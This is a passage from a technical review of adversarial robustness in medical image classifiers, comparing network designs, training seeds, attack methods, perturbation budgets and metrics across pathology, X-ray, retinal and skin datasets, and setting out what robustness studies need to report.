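On the stomach slides, ResNet-50's AUC fell to 0.380 at the smallest attack budget and 0.000 at the largest. The transformer was again significantly more robust.

The abstract's description of the transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust" overstates the result. On a sample of 450 image tiles from the kidney slides, PGD with the 0.0015 budget succeeded 50.2% of the time against ResNet-50 and 14.4% against the transformer, a ratio of about 3.5. With a budget of 0.1, at which a doctor might begin to notice the change, the rates were 64.0% and 60.9%. In these experiments, the transformer had a substantial advantage only within a certain range of budgets.

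The test slides came from hospitals that supplied no training slides, so the clean AUCs are external validation results. The two designs therefore performed equally well on slides from new hospitals but very differently under attack. This is some evidence against the view that both failures have a single cause, but it isn't decisive. Two designs are too few to establish a correlation, and the researchers had standardised the colours of all the slides, which removes one of the main differences between hospitals.

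Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found two reasons why the transformer was harder to fool. Its gradients were consistently smaller, so a tiny change to the pixels raised its loss by less, and its internal representations kept the cancer subtypes further apart, both before and during an attack. However, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports that medical images with imperceptible differences can have very different representations in a transformer, so stable representations can't be a general property of transformers.

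Small gradients only partly explain the result, because they need an explanation themselves. The transformer had more weights than ResNet-50 and was pretrained on more images. To check whether either difference mattered, the researchers repeated the attacks on BiT, a convolutional network that also had more weights and pretraining data than ResNet-50. PGD succeeded against BiT 45.6% of the time at the 0.0015 budget, so size and extra data were probably not enough to protect a network. The many smaller differences between the designs remain possible explanations.

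In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) show how much the choice of attack budget can affect a comparison. They trained ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size on ImageNet, and the two reached accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%. With a budget of 0.001, ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 17.8% and the transformer's was 22.1%. With a budget of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

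They then trained both networks adversarially. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the transformer's accuracy was 35.5% and ResNet-50's was 26.4%. ResNet-50 normally uses an activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) with a sharp corner. When they replaced it with the smooth one that transformers use, ResNet-50's accuracy under attack rose to 35.5%, the same as the transformer's. The transformer's lead had come from its activation function, which works just as well in a convolutional network.

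Bai and colleagues found, however, that the transformer did better on corrupted and unusual photographs without adversarial training, and they attributed most of the advantage to its design. So the same two designs can perform equally well under attack but differently on shifted data, the reverse of the result for the pathology slides.

A later medical study, *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (Sadik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict the pathology result, but its comparison may have been unfair. The researchers trained a vision transformer and ResNet-50 on photographs of five skin conditions, reaching clean accuracies of 94.4% and 94.2%. Under PGD, the transformer's accuracy fell to 27.6% and ResNet-50's to 70.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to the way transformers compare all patches with one another. However, they appear to have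 computed the attacked images on the transformer and then reused them on ResNet-50. If so, the transformer faced a white-box attack and ResNet-50 a transfer attack, which is usually weaker.

Attacks may transfer especially easily between transformers. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), attacks computed on one medical transformer succeeded against others 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. A hospital's transformer might therefore be harder to attack directly but easier to attack through a substitute model. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a single faint noise pattern can disrupt several large pathology models. *AMGAA*, which proposes another attack on transformers, calls their supposed robustness advantage controversial and notes that attacks on selected patches can fool transformers more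 easily than they fool convolutional networks.

### Shallow and deep networks

Medical researchers often use large networks designed for everyday photographs, even where smaller ones classify the scans equally well. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness for medical images* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the extra complexity makes these networks easier to attack. It compares CBR-LargeT, a plain five-layer convolutional network, with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers.

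The networks had three tasks: detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, detecting melanoma in skin images, and sorting cross-sectional retinal scans into four classes. The researchers trained every network from scratch ten times on each dataset, with a new random split of the images each time. They then ran white-box attacks targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives average accuracy. The PGD budgets appear to be in grey levels.

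| Network | X-ray, clean | X-ray, budget 1 | Skin, budget 0.1 | Retina, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.4% | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4% | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4% | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

On chest X-rays, the five networks' accuracies were within about one point of each other before the attack and as much as 88 points apart during it. Each attack budget was chosen because it produced the widest gap, so other budgets would give smaller ones. Even so, the chest X-ray results are much stronger evidence than the skin-lesion comparison that networks with similar held-out accuracy can differ greatly in robustness.

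The X-ray result is also the most reliable of the three. In the paper's results on clean images, each of the four ResNets has the same average accuracy on the skin dataset as on the retina dataset, to two decimal places, although the standard deviations differ. This looks like a copying error. If so, the true clean accuracies for one of those datasets are unknown.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust. They advise hospitals that lack the expertise to defend against attacks to choose the smallest network that performs adequately. Most of the support for their conclusion comes from CBR-LargeT, the shallowest of the five networks. But CBR-LargeT also differs from the ResNets in having larger filters and no skip connections, the shortcuts that carry information past a layer. It may not be the smallest network either, since the layer sizes given in the paper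 imply about 8.5 million weights.

The evidence is weaker among the ResNets, which share a design. The eight-layer version was the most robust of the four under PGD on all three datasets, but robustness showed no consistent trend between 20 and 50 layers. Under FGSM on the retinal scans, the 50-layer version was the most robust.

Focus on the relevant anatomy doesn't seem to explain the difference in robustness, although the paper offers saliency maps as an explanation. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influence a network's answer. CBR-LargeT's maps were more concentrated on the relevant anatomy than ResNet-50's, which might well make a network harder to fool. But after adversarial training, ResNet-8 was more robust than ResNet-50 on both the X-rays and the skin images, although its maps were more scattered.

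Adversarial training also changed the ranking. On the retinal scans, ResNet-50 became the most robust of the ResNets, with 68.0% accuracy under attack compared with 47.3% for ResNet-8. It was also the most accurate on clean scans. On chest X-rays, ResNet-8 was best on both measures. Held-out accuracy was therefore a very poor guide to the robustness of ordinary networks, but after adversarial training the most accurate network was also the most robust on two of the three datasets.

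In studies of everyday photographs, larger networks tend to be more robust. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that this was usually true among networks of the same design, but that size was a poor guide across designs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights, but its average covers random changes, masks and corruptions, none of which follows the network's gradient. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found only a weak relation between size and robustness among large pathology models. Together, these studies give a hospital little reason to choose a network by its size.

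### Rankings on seven benchmark datasets

A quirk in a single dataset could favour one design. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, repeated the comparison on seven MedMNIST datasets. They trained four networks, each with fewer than a million weights, on only 50 images per class. They did this five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training.

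The table gives each network's average rank across the datasets, where 1 is best. The ranks on each dataset are based on results averaged over five kinds of corruption, and over FGSM and PGD attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
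| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

The networks kept the same order on corrupted images, but ABMIL rose from third place to first under PGD attack. This suggests that held-out accuracy predicts performance on corrupted images better than it predicts performance under attack.

ABMIL's rise is less impressive than it looks. On the blood cell dataset, ABMIL scored 0.232 on clean images and TransMIL scored 0.634, on a 0-to-1 measure that weights every class equally. Under PGD, they scored 0.102 and 0.108. ABMIL kept a larger share of its score mainly because that score was so low to begin with. In the extreme case, no change to the images can lower the score of a network that gives the same answer for every image.

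The pneumonia dataset avoids this problem because three of the networks had similar clean AUCs, 0.813 for ZACH-ViT, 0.808 for TransMIL and 0.804 for ABMIL. Under PGD the order reversed, with AUCs of 0.231, 0.242 and 0.309 respectively. But ABMIL's AUC under attack had a standard deviation of 0.068 across seeds, nearly as large as its lead over ZACH-ViT, so five runs are too few to confirm the reversal.

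Held-out accuracy doesn't perfectly predict how well a network handles corrupted images either. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on slides of bowel tissue from the same benchmark. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images. It also did better on out-of-focus images, by 72.3% to 66.0%, but the two were almost equal under motion blur and changes in colour saturation.

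### The same network trained again

A difference between two designs under attack can safely be credited to the designs only if training the same design twice gives similar results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that it often doesn't. They trace this to underspecification, meaning that held-out performance can't distinguish between the many networks that training could produce. Details such as the random starting weights therefore decide which one the developers get.

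One test for underspecification is to train the same network several times, changing only the seed, and confirm that the held-out results are nearly equal. The next step is to apply a stress test, such as images from a new camera. If every network gets worse by the same amount, the new images are harder, but if the amounts differ, the training procedure was underspecified.

One study trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. The training images came from clinics in the United States and India and from four types of camera. The versions differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage, and they performed similarly on held-out images. Their AUCs varied more on images from a fifth type of camera. Some extra variation was inevitable with only 287 of these images, compared with 3,712 in the standard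 test, but a statistical test found more than the sample size would explain (p = 0.007).

Calibration is how well a network's predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. Two of the ten networks also had almost identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic choosing between them could not have predicted this difference from the held-out results.

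The second medical experiment used ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions. The versions' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. For one common skin type, this variation probably reflected a real difference between the networks (p = 0.03), but for another it was consistent with chance. D'Amour and colleagues treat this experiment as exploratory.

A larger experiment on everyday photographs shows the same thing more clearly. Across 50 versions of ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on held-out images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The versions that did slightly better on held-out images were not reliably better on pixelated ones.

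Robustness to attack can vary even more between networks than performance on these stress tests. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy, so the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.057 points. They then used a program that tries to prove that no image within the budget changes the answer, rather than attacking the networks. With a budget of 0.007, or about two grey levels, the program succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks.

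A proof rules out the possibility that a stronger attack would have succeeded. However, the program stopped after five minutes, and some networks may be harder to analyse than others. On images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points, but some of that variation was probably noise, because networks that did well on one half of the test images often did not do well on the other half.

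Rodriguez and colleagues report similar evidence from medical images. The accuracy of their ten ResNet-32 networks for skin images had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on clean images and 15.8 points under PGD. The networks differed in their training and test images as well as their seeds, so the spread can't be attributed to the seed alone. Still, two people who each trained ResNet-32 once could have reached very different estimates of its robustness.

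This weakens the comparison between InceptionV4 and MobileNet, because Paschali and colleagues report only one set of results for each design. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated how often such comparisons lead to the wrong conclusion about which method is better. They assumed that retraining shifts a network's accuracy by about 1 point, which is typical of ordinary tests in medical imaging. Even with so small a shift, a researcher would need a lead of more than 3 points to be confident that one method is better. If robust accuracy shifts by 10 points or more, a lead of 6.9 points between two single networks could easily be luck. The 73-point gap between CBR-LargeT and ResNet-8 on chest X-rays, averaged over ten runs each, is much too large to be luck.

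### Why equal accuracy leaves the cause open

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure. In a structural failure, a network can only reach the highest accuracy on the training data by using a feature that won't work elsewhere, so every well-trained network develops the same fault. Reliance on the metal tokens in Zech's chest X-rays is probably an example.

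Nearly all ordinary networks fail once the attack budget is large enough, and attacks that fool one network often fool others, which suggests that they share a fault. Networks differ much more in how small a change can fool them, and this seems to depend partly on their design and partly on chance.

Comparing trained networks can't identify the fault they share, because either fragile features or a shortage of training images could make two equally accurate networks differ in robustness. Network designs also differ in many ways at once, and the choice of activation function alone can affect robustness, so even a large, repeatable gap doesn't show which difference caused it.

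These comparisons also can't settle whether poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability are one failure. The ten retinal networks had similar held-out results but performed differently on images from a new camera, just as other networks with similar test accuracy perform differently under attack. Held-out accuracy revealed neither problem, but the two could still be separate. D'Amour and colleagues didn't attack the retinal networks, so nobody knows whether those that performed best with the new camera would also have been the most robust to attack.

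## How the choice of attack and metric changes the comparison

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the error can be. It reports several attacks on the same ResNet-18, which detects diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, all with a budget of one grey level.

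| Attack | Accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | – |
| PGD, transferred from another network | 47.5% | – |
| FGSM | 47.1% | 0.6 s |
| PGD, 20 steps | 21.3% | 22.6 s |
| Square Attack | 13.3% | 548.1 s |
| AutoAttack | 12.8% | 738.6 s |

A study that used only FGSM would report that the network keeps two-thirds of its accuracy, when the true share is at most 18%. FGSM takes only one step, and the transfer attack follows another network's gradient, so both are bound to miss many changes that would fool the network. The PGD result is more surprising, because PGD had full access to the network yet did less damage than Square Attack, which ignores the gradient and instead tries random changes and keeps those that help. PGD's steps were probably too coarse, because Dong and colleagues fixed each one at one grey level, which was the entire budget.

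### Hidden gradients

A network's gradient can also be useless to an attacker even when harmful perturbations exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens. If a network first rounds the pixel values, a tiny change usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. If the network alters each image at random, the gradient changes every time the attacker computes it. If the computation is extremely long, the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

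An attacker can get round all three ways of hiding gradients. For rounding, the attacker keeps the rounding step when computing the network's answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For long computations, a change of variables can avoid the unstable part. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Adversarial training did not rely on hidden gradients, and their attacks did not overturn its results.

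They also list five warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one
- an attack that ignores the gradient beats a white-box attack
- an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified
- random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed
- a larger budget does not increase the attack's success

Dong's retinal network showed the second sign even though it had no defence, so the signs can come from a badly tuned attack as well as from a hidden gradient. A network that shows none of the five signs may still have a hidden gradient, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

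*A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues, 2019) defends a network by adding layers that respond strongly only to features close to learned reference points. On 200 chest X-rays, five-step attacks reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74% to 0%, but left the defended network at 63% to 65%. The researchers checked for several of the warning signs and found none. On handwritten digits, the strongest of their attacks left the defended network with 64.25% accuracy, but a later, stronger attack reduced that to 0%. Nobody seems to have repeated this stronger test on the X-ray network, but its reported accuracy under attack now deserves little trust.

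### What AutoAttack does

The later test was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so they don't need tuning for each network, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack.

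One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss, cross-entropy, which can hide the gradient by accident. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's raw scores by 1,000. Its decisions stay the same, but its confidence in the correct class becomes so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein use a ratio instead. If z stands for the raw scores and y for the correct class, the attacker tries to raise

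−(z_y − largest other z) / (largest z − third-largest z)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. One network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs kept 79.7% accuracy under the new PGD with cross-entropy, but 41.2% under the version with the ratio.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks with published defences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in about a quarter of cases. Robust accuracy also falls when an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. One defended network kept 79.3% accuracy under the boundary attack, 32.3% under the PGD version with the ratio and 20.4% under Square Attack, but it classified only 18.5% of images correctly under all of them. Averaging across attacks, as Paschali and colleagues did for their skin-lesion networks, would have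 given a much higher figure. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended networks, lists such averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark.

The ratio requires a third-largest score, and the version in the standard suite requires a fourth, but many medical networks have only two classes, diseased and healthy. AutoAttack therefore can't run in full on them, and the attack that must be left out is the one Croce and Hein found most reliable. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others fell behind by 59 points or more on at least one network. A two-class study that reports "AutoAttack" should therefore name the attacks used.

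*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, but Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* reports lower robust accuracy with a newer method on nearly 50 defended networks. An unusual defence also needs testing with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a detector for attacked radiology images, treats the failure to craft an adaptive attack as evidence for the detector. This is weak evidence, because a single attack that works is enough to defeat a defence.

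### Chest X-ray rankings that change with the test

Even with a single attack method, the choice of scans and metric can decide which network looks most robust. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 earlier papers and found that each used only one chest X-ray dataset. They then compared six DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different collection and scoring 18 conditions. They attacked the networks using PGD with 25 steps and a budget of one grey level.

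Their metric, k-robust accuracy, is the share of a scan's k most probable true labels that are also among the network's k highest-scoring labels under attack. The table gives white-box results as percentages.

| Training scans | NIH, k = 1 | NIH, k = 3 | CheXpert, k = 1 | PadChest, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 | 21.4 | 34.4 | 3.3 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 34.9 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
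| MIMIC | 8.2 | 27.9 | 5.7 | 17.5 |
| RSNA | 8.1 | 21.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.8 | 32.1 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

On NIH scans, the NIH network was the most robust at k = 1 and the PadChest network was the most robust at k = 3. On PadChest scans, the NIH network dropped to second from last. Changing the architecture also gave mixed results. When trained on all three collections, DenseNet-121 scored higher than ResNet-50 on NIH scans (4.8% vs 3.3%) but lower on PadChest scans (8.6% vs 11.4%).

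Ghamizi and colleagues next aimed the attack at diseases that rarely occur with the network's original answer, since confusing unrelated diseases could do more harm. The NIH network's accuracy at k = 1 fell from 13.8% to 2.7%. The RSNA network's accuracy was 0%, yet it had the lowest mean squared error of the six and so was the most robust by that metric. The metrics can disagree because squared error depends on how far the scores move, and a small movement can change their order.

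These results are good evidence that rankings are unstable, but they don't reliably measure how robust any of the networks is. Attacks computed on the combined network left it with 4.8% accuracy at k = 1, while attacks transferred from the other five left it with only 2.3% to 2.5%. Accuracy at k = 1 also rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew, which is impossible for true robust accuracy, because a larger budget allows every image that a smaller one does. Athalye lists both as warning signs. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few for the larger budgets. They also argue that earlier reports of 100% attack success were far from true, but a stronger attack might well have reached 100% here too.

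The paper doesn't report k-accuracy for unattacked scans, so the attack may not have caused all of the errors. Also, if a scan shows only one disease, the other 17 labels tie for second place, so the "correct" top three is partly arbitrary.

If poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability are one failure, training on data from more hospitals should improve robustness. The combined network provides a test of this. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets reduces robustness, but at k = 1 and k = 3 the combined network was more robust than the single-source networks in three comparisons and less robust in three. Each comparison used the single-source network's own kind of scan. The attack is too unreliable for the experiment to support either answer.

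### What makes an attack transfer

The result of a transfer attack depends on both how fragile the target network is and how closely it resembles the surrogate, the network the attacker trained. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) varied this resemblance. Their three tasks were detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, labelling 14 findings in NIH chest X-rays, and detecting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in pathology images. They used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, and the table averages AUC over both designs and over FGSM and PGD attacks.

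| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, untrained start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same design, neither pretrained | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different designs, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different designs, neither pretrained | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

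Pretraining both networks on ImageNet photographs made attacks transfer much better between them on the retinal images and X-rays, even when their designs differed, but less well on the pathology images. Pretraining also improved clean performance most on the retinal images and not at all on the pathology images. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks that benefit more from pretraining keep more of what they learned from photographs, and so end up more alike.

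The attack was also stronger when the surrogate trained on the target's own images. When the two networks had the same design and neither was pretrained, this attack reduced the target's AUC to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.41 on the three tasks. When the surrogate trained on an equal number of different images from the same source, the AUC fell only to 0.56, 0.56 and 0.67. Halving that set of different images weakened the attack further, raising the AUC to 0.75 on retinal images and slightly, to 0.59, on X-rays.

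These results weaken the argument that Finlayson's attack did not exploit blind spots. That argument relied on how well the attack transferred between two networks, but the networks shared a design and probably the same pretraining, so they may have shared blind spots too. The results also mean that when one hospital's network appears more robust than another's, the difference may only reflect which network the surrogate resembled more.

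### Grey levels and visibility

A perturbation budget is hard to interpret without its scale. Bortsova's main budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 of 255 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget would be about 5 grey levels.

An ordinary 8-bit image stores only whole grey levels, so saving it removes any change smaller than half a level. The largest budget in Ghaffari Laleh's main pathology comparison was about 0.4 of a level, so those attacks would work only for someone able to feed unrounded pixel values directly into the network. They still measure how sensitive the network is. Hospital X-ray files often store 4,096 levels, so a change of the same relative size would be about six levels and would survive saving.

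The upper limit is the change a reader would notice, which varies with the type of image. Bortsova and colleagues compared original and attacked images side by side. At 2.5 grey levels, they could faintly see the perturbation in chest X-rays, but it was almost invisible in the retinal and pathology images. They were judging their own attacks, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts. *When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks medical models that produce text, comes closer to such a study. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, scored the quality of the attacked images on a five-point scale. Visibility also depends on viewing conditions. Radiologists often stretch a narrow band of greys across the display's full brightness range to bring out faint detail. If the band covers a quarter of the original range, a change of 2.5 levels looks like a change of 10.

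Attacks that limit the change to each pixel also leave out other subtle changes. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* found that images altered by a generative model remained the hardest to defend against, even when 75% of the training examples were adversarial. A network that is robust to attacks within this limit may therefore still fail on other changes that a radiologist would overlook.

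### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers sometimes report the attack's success rate instead of accuracy, but they calculate it in different ways. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* counts every image that the network misclassifies after the attack, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Its networks were trained on everyday photographs and not on the medical images, so most of their answers were probably wrong before the attack, leaving few correct ones to change. This would explain why the white-box success rate against convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% while the maximum perturbation rose from 2 to 32 grey levels. It is a simpler explanation than the paper's conclusion that success has little to do with the size of the perturbation. Counting the initial errors also undermines the paper's finding that attacks transfer especially well between transformers.

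Counting only the images that the network first classified correctly solves this problem, but not the one that rare diseases cause. For example, a network might be tested on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a disease. It detects 40 of the 50 and correctly clears 900 of the 950 healthy scans. One attack makes it miss all 40 detected cases, while another makes 40 of the correctly cleared scans look diseased. Each attack changes 40 of the 940 correct answers, a success rate of 4.3%. But the network detects no disease after the first attack, whereas after the second it still detects 80% of cases and its accuracy on healthy scans falls only from 94.7% to 90.5%.

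When a network gives several labels per scan, robust accuracy also depends on whether the metric scores each label separately or counts the whole scan as wrong if any label is wrong. If each of 14 labels has a 95% chance of staying correct under attack, independently of the others, robust accuracy is 95% by the first method and 49% by the second.

### Random perturbations instead of the worst one

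Some researchers argue that the worst case is the wrong thing to measure in a clinic. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (July 2026), Zhang and colleagues ask how often random perturbations cause errors, instead of whether any perturbation can. For a scan x with label y, they define probabilistic robustness as

P [ h(x + δ) = y ], with δ drawn at random from within the budget

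If one perturbation in 1,000 causes an error, the probability of a correct answer under a randomly drawn perturbation δ is 0.999, but the scan counts as a failure in robust accuracy. That probability depends on how one draws δ. Ordinary mistakes also lower it, since the network's answer has to match the correct label and not just stay the same.

The experiment used PathMNIST, the nine-class bowel-tissue dataset in MedMNIST, with six kinds of corruption. ResNet-18 was 90.7% accurate on clean images. Its probabilistic robustness was 62.8% and 76.8% for the two directions of brightness change, and 40.2% for motion blur. The corresponding figures for ResNet-50 were 67.9%, 77.0% and 40.7%. Blur and brightness changes can alter pixels by far more than a few grey levels, so these robustness figures are best read as accuracy on corrupted images. They measure a failure to generalise to degraded images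 and do not show how either network would respond to an attack.

Bortsova's control experiment shows that adversarial perturbations can reduce performance far more than random changes of the same size. The researchers shuffled the pixels of each adversarial perturbation, which kept the size of every change but destroyed the pattern. At 2.5 grey levels, transferred FGSM perturbations reduced the AUC from 0.86 to 0.44 on retinal images, from 0.75 to 0.55 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.56 on pathology images. With the shuffled perturbations, the AUC was 0.85, 0.75 and 0.87, respectively.

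High accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee average-case robustness either. *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a contrived classifier that answers at random whenever an image looks statistically unlike a real photograph. Its estimated accuracy is 90.6% on ordinary test images and 11.0% on images with random changes of up to eight grey levels. This example shows that held-out accuracy, average-case robustness and worst-case robustness are separate properties.

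Average robustness is most useful as a measure when nobody is attacking the network, because scanner noise is not chosen to fool it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against the worst case is too conservative and that robustness to most perturbations is a better target. But the value of an average depends on which perturbations are included. Stammel's results with pneumonia networks showed that simple corruptions can be a poor guide to the effect of a real change of scanner. Ruling out rare errors by sampling also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than one perturbation in 10,000 causes an error on a given scan, a researcher needs about 30,000 random trials without a failure. As a compromise, *PRoA* (Zhang et al., 2022) proposes bounding the probability of failure and treating the worst case as the limit where the tolerated probability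 is zero.

Average accuracy over realistic changes is a better measure of harm from ordinary use than worst-case accuracy. But the worst case is still needed to decide whether poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability are the same failure. Accuracy at a new hospital and accuracy under random corruption are both averages, so a correlation between them would not show whether poor generalisation is related to vulnerability to attacks.

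### What a study needs to report

Mouton and colleagues provide a good starting point. For adversarially trained networks on five MedMNIST datasets, they list accuracy averaged over the classes with no attack and under AutoAttack at four grey levels. On the pneumonia X-rays, for example, it was 83.7% and 73.9%. The same metric appears on both sides, so a reader can see how much the attack cost. To compare robustness with generalisation, a study needs at least the following:

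- Results for the same trained networks on held-out, external and attacked scans, all in the same metric. For a diagnostic task, this should include the share of diseased and healthy scans classified correctly at a fixed threshold. Several training runs are needed to show how much the results vary by chance.
- The attack budget in grey levels, the number of levels in the stored image, and who judged whether the change was visible. The study should try several budgets, including some small enough to leave differences between networks.
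- The attacks, with their step sizes, numbers of steps and loss functions, and what the attacker knew about the target. At least one attack should work without gradients, and any defence needs an adaptive attack. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails.
- The rule for counting a success, including how it treats scans that were already misclassified and scans with several labels.

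## Medical and natural image datasets compared

Network design, random seeds and the choice of attack all affect how robust a network appears, but the images may matter too. Photographs of a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere, whereas a scan with a small tumour can look nearly the same as a healthy one. If this similarity makes medical images harder to learn from and easier to attack, poor generalisation and adversarial vulnerability would share a cause in the dataset.

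### How much more fragile are medical networks?

Ma and colleagues argue that medical networks are easier to attack than networks for everyday photographs. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on three two-class tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. They then attacked the networks with perturbations of at most 1/255.

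| Task | Clean AUC | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.82 | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Chest X-ray | 0.61 | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Skin | 0.79 | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

For comparison, Ma et al. cite a perturbation budget of more than 8/255 for everyday photographs, from another study that used targeted attacks. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted in Ma et al.'s untargeted attacks. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two classes, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 998 of the 999 wrong answers would count as successes only for an untargeted attack.

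Untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks make a fairer comparison. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports PGD results for a version of ResNet-50 at very small perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports them for ResNet-50 at a budget of two grey levels. The table shows these results beside Ma's for chest X-rays.

| Images | Budget (grey levels) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
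|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.3 | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 1 | 94.0% | 0% |
| Photographs | 0.26 | 77.6% | 28.2% |
| Photographs | 0.77 | 77.6% | 3.2% |
| Photographs | 1.3 | 77.6% | 1.2% |
| Photographs | 2 | 76.0% | 0.05% |

Ma and colleagues measure how hard a network is to attack by the budget at which about 99% of attacks succeed. That budget was at most 0.3 grey levels for the chest X-ray network and between 1.3 and 2 for the photograph networks. The chest network was still several times more fragile, but the gap is much smaller than the borrowed figure implies. Part of the remaining gap may come from the attacks used, since the ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues tested with the stronger AutoAttack kept only 17.8% accuracy at about 0.26 grey levels.

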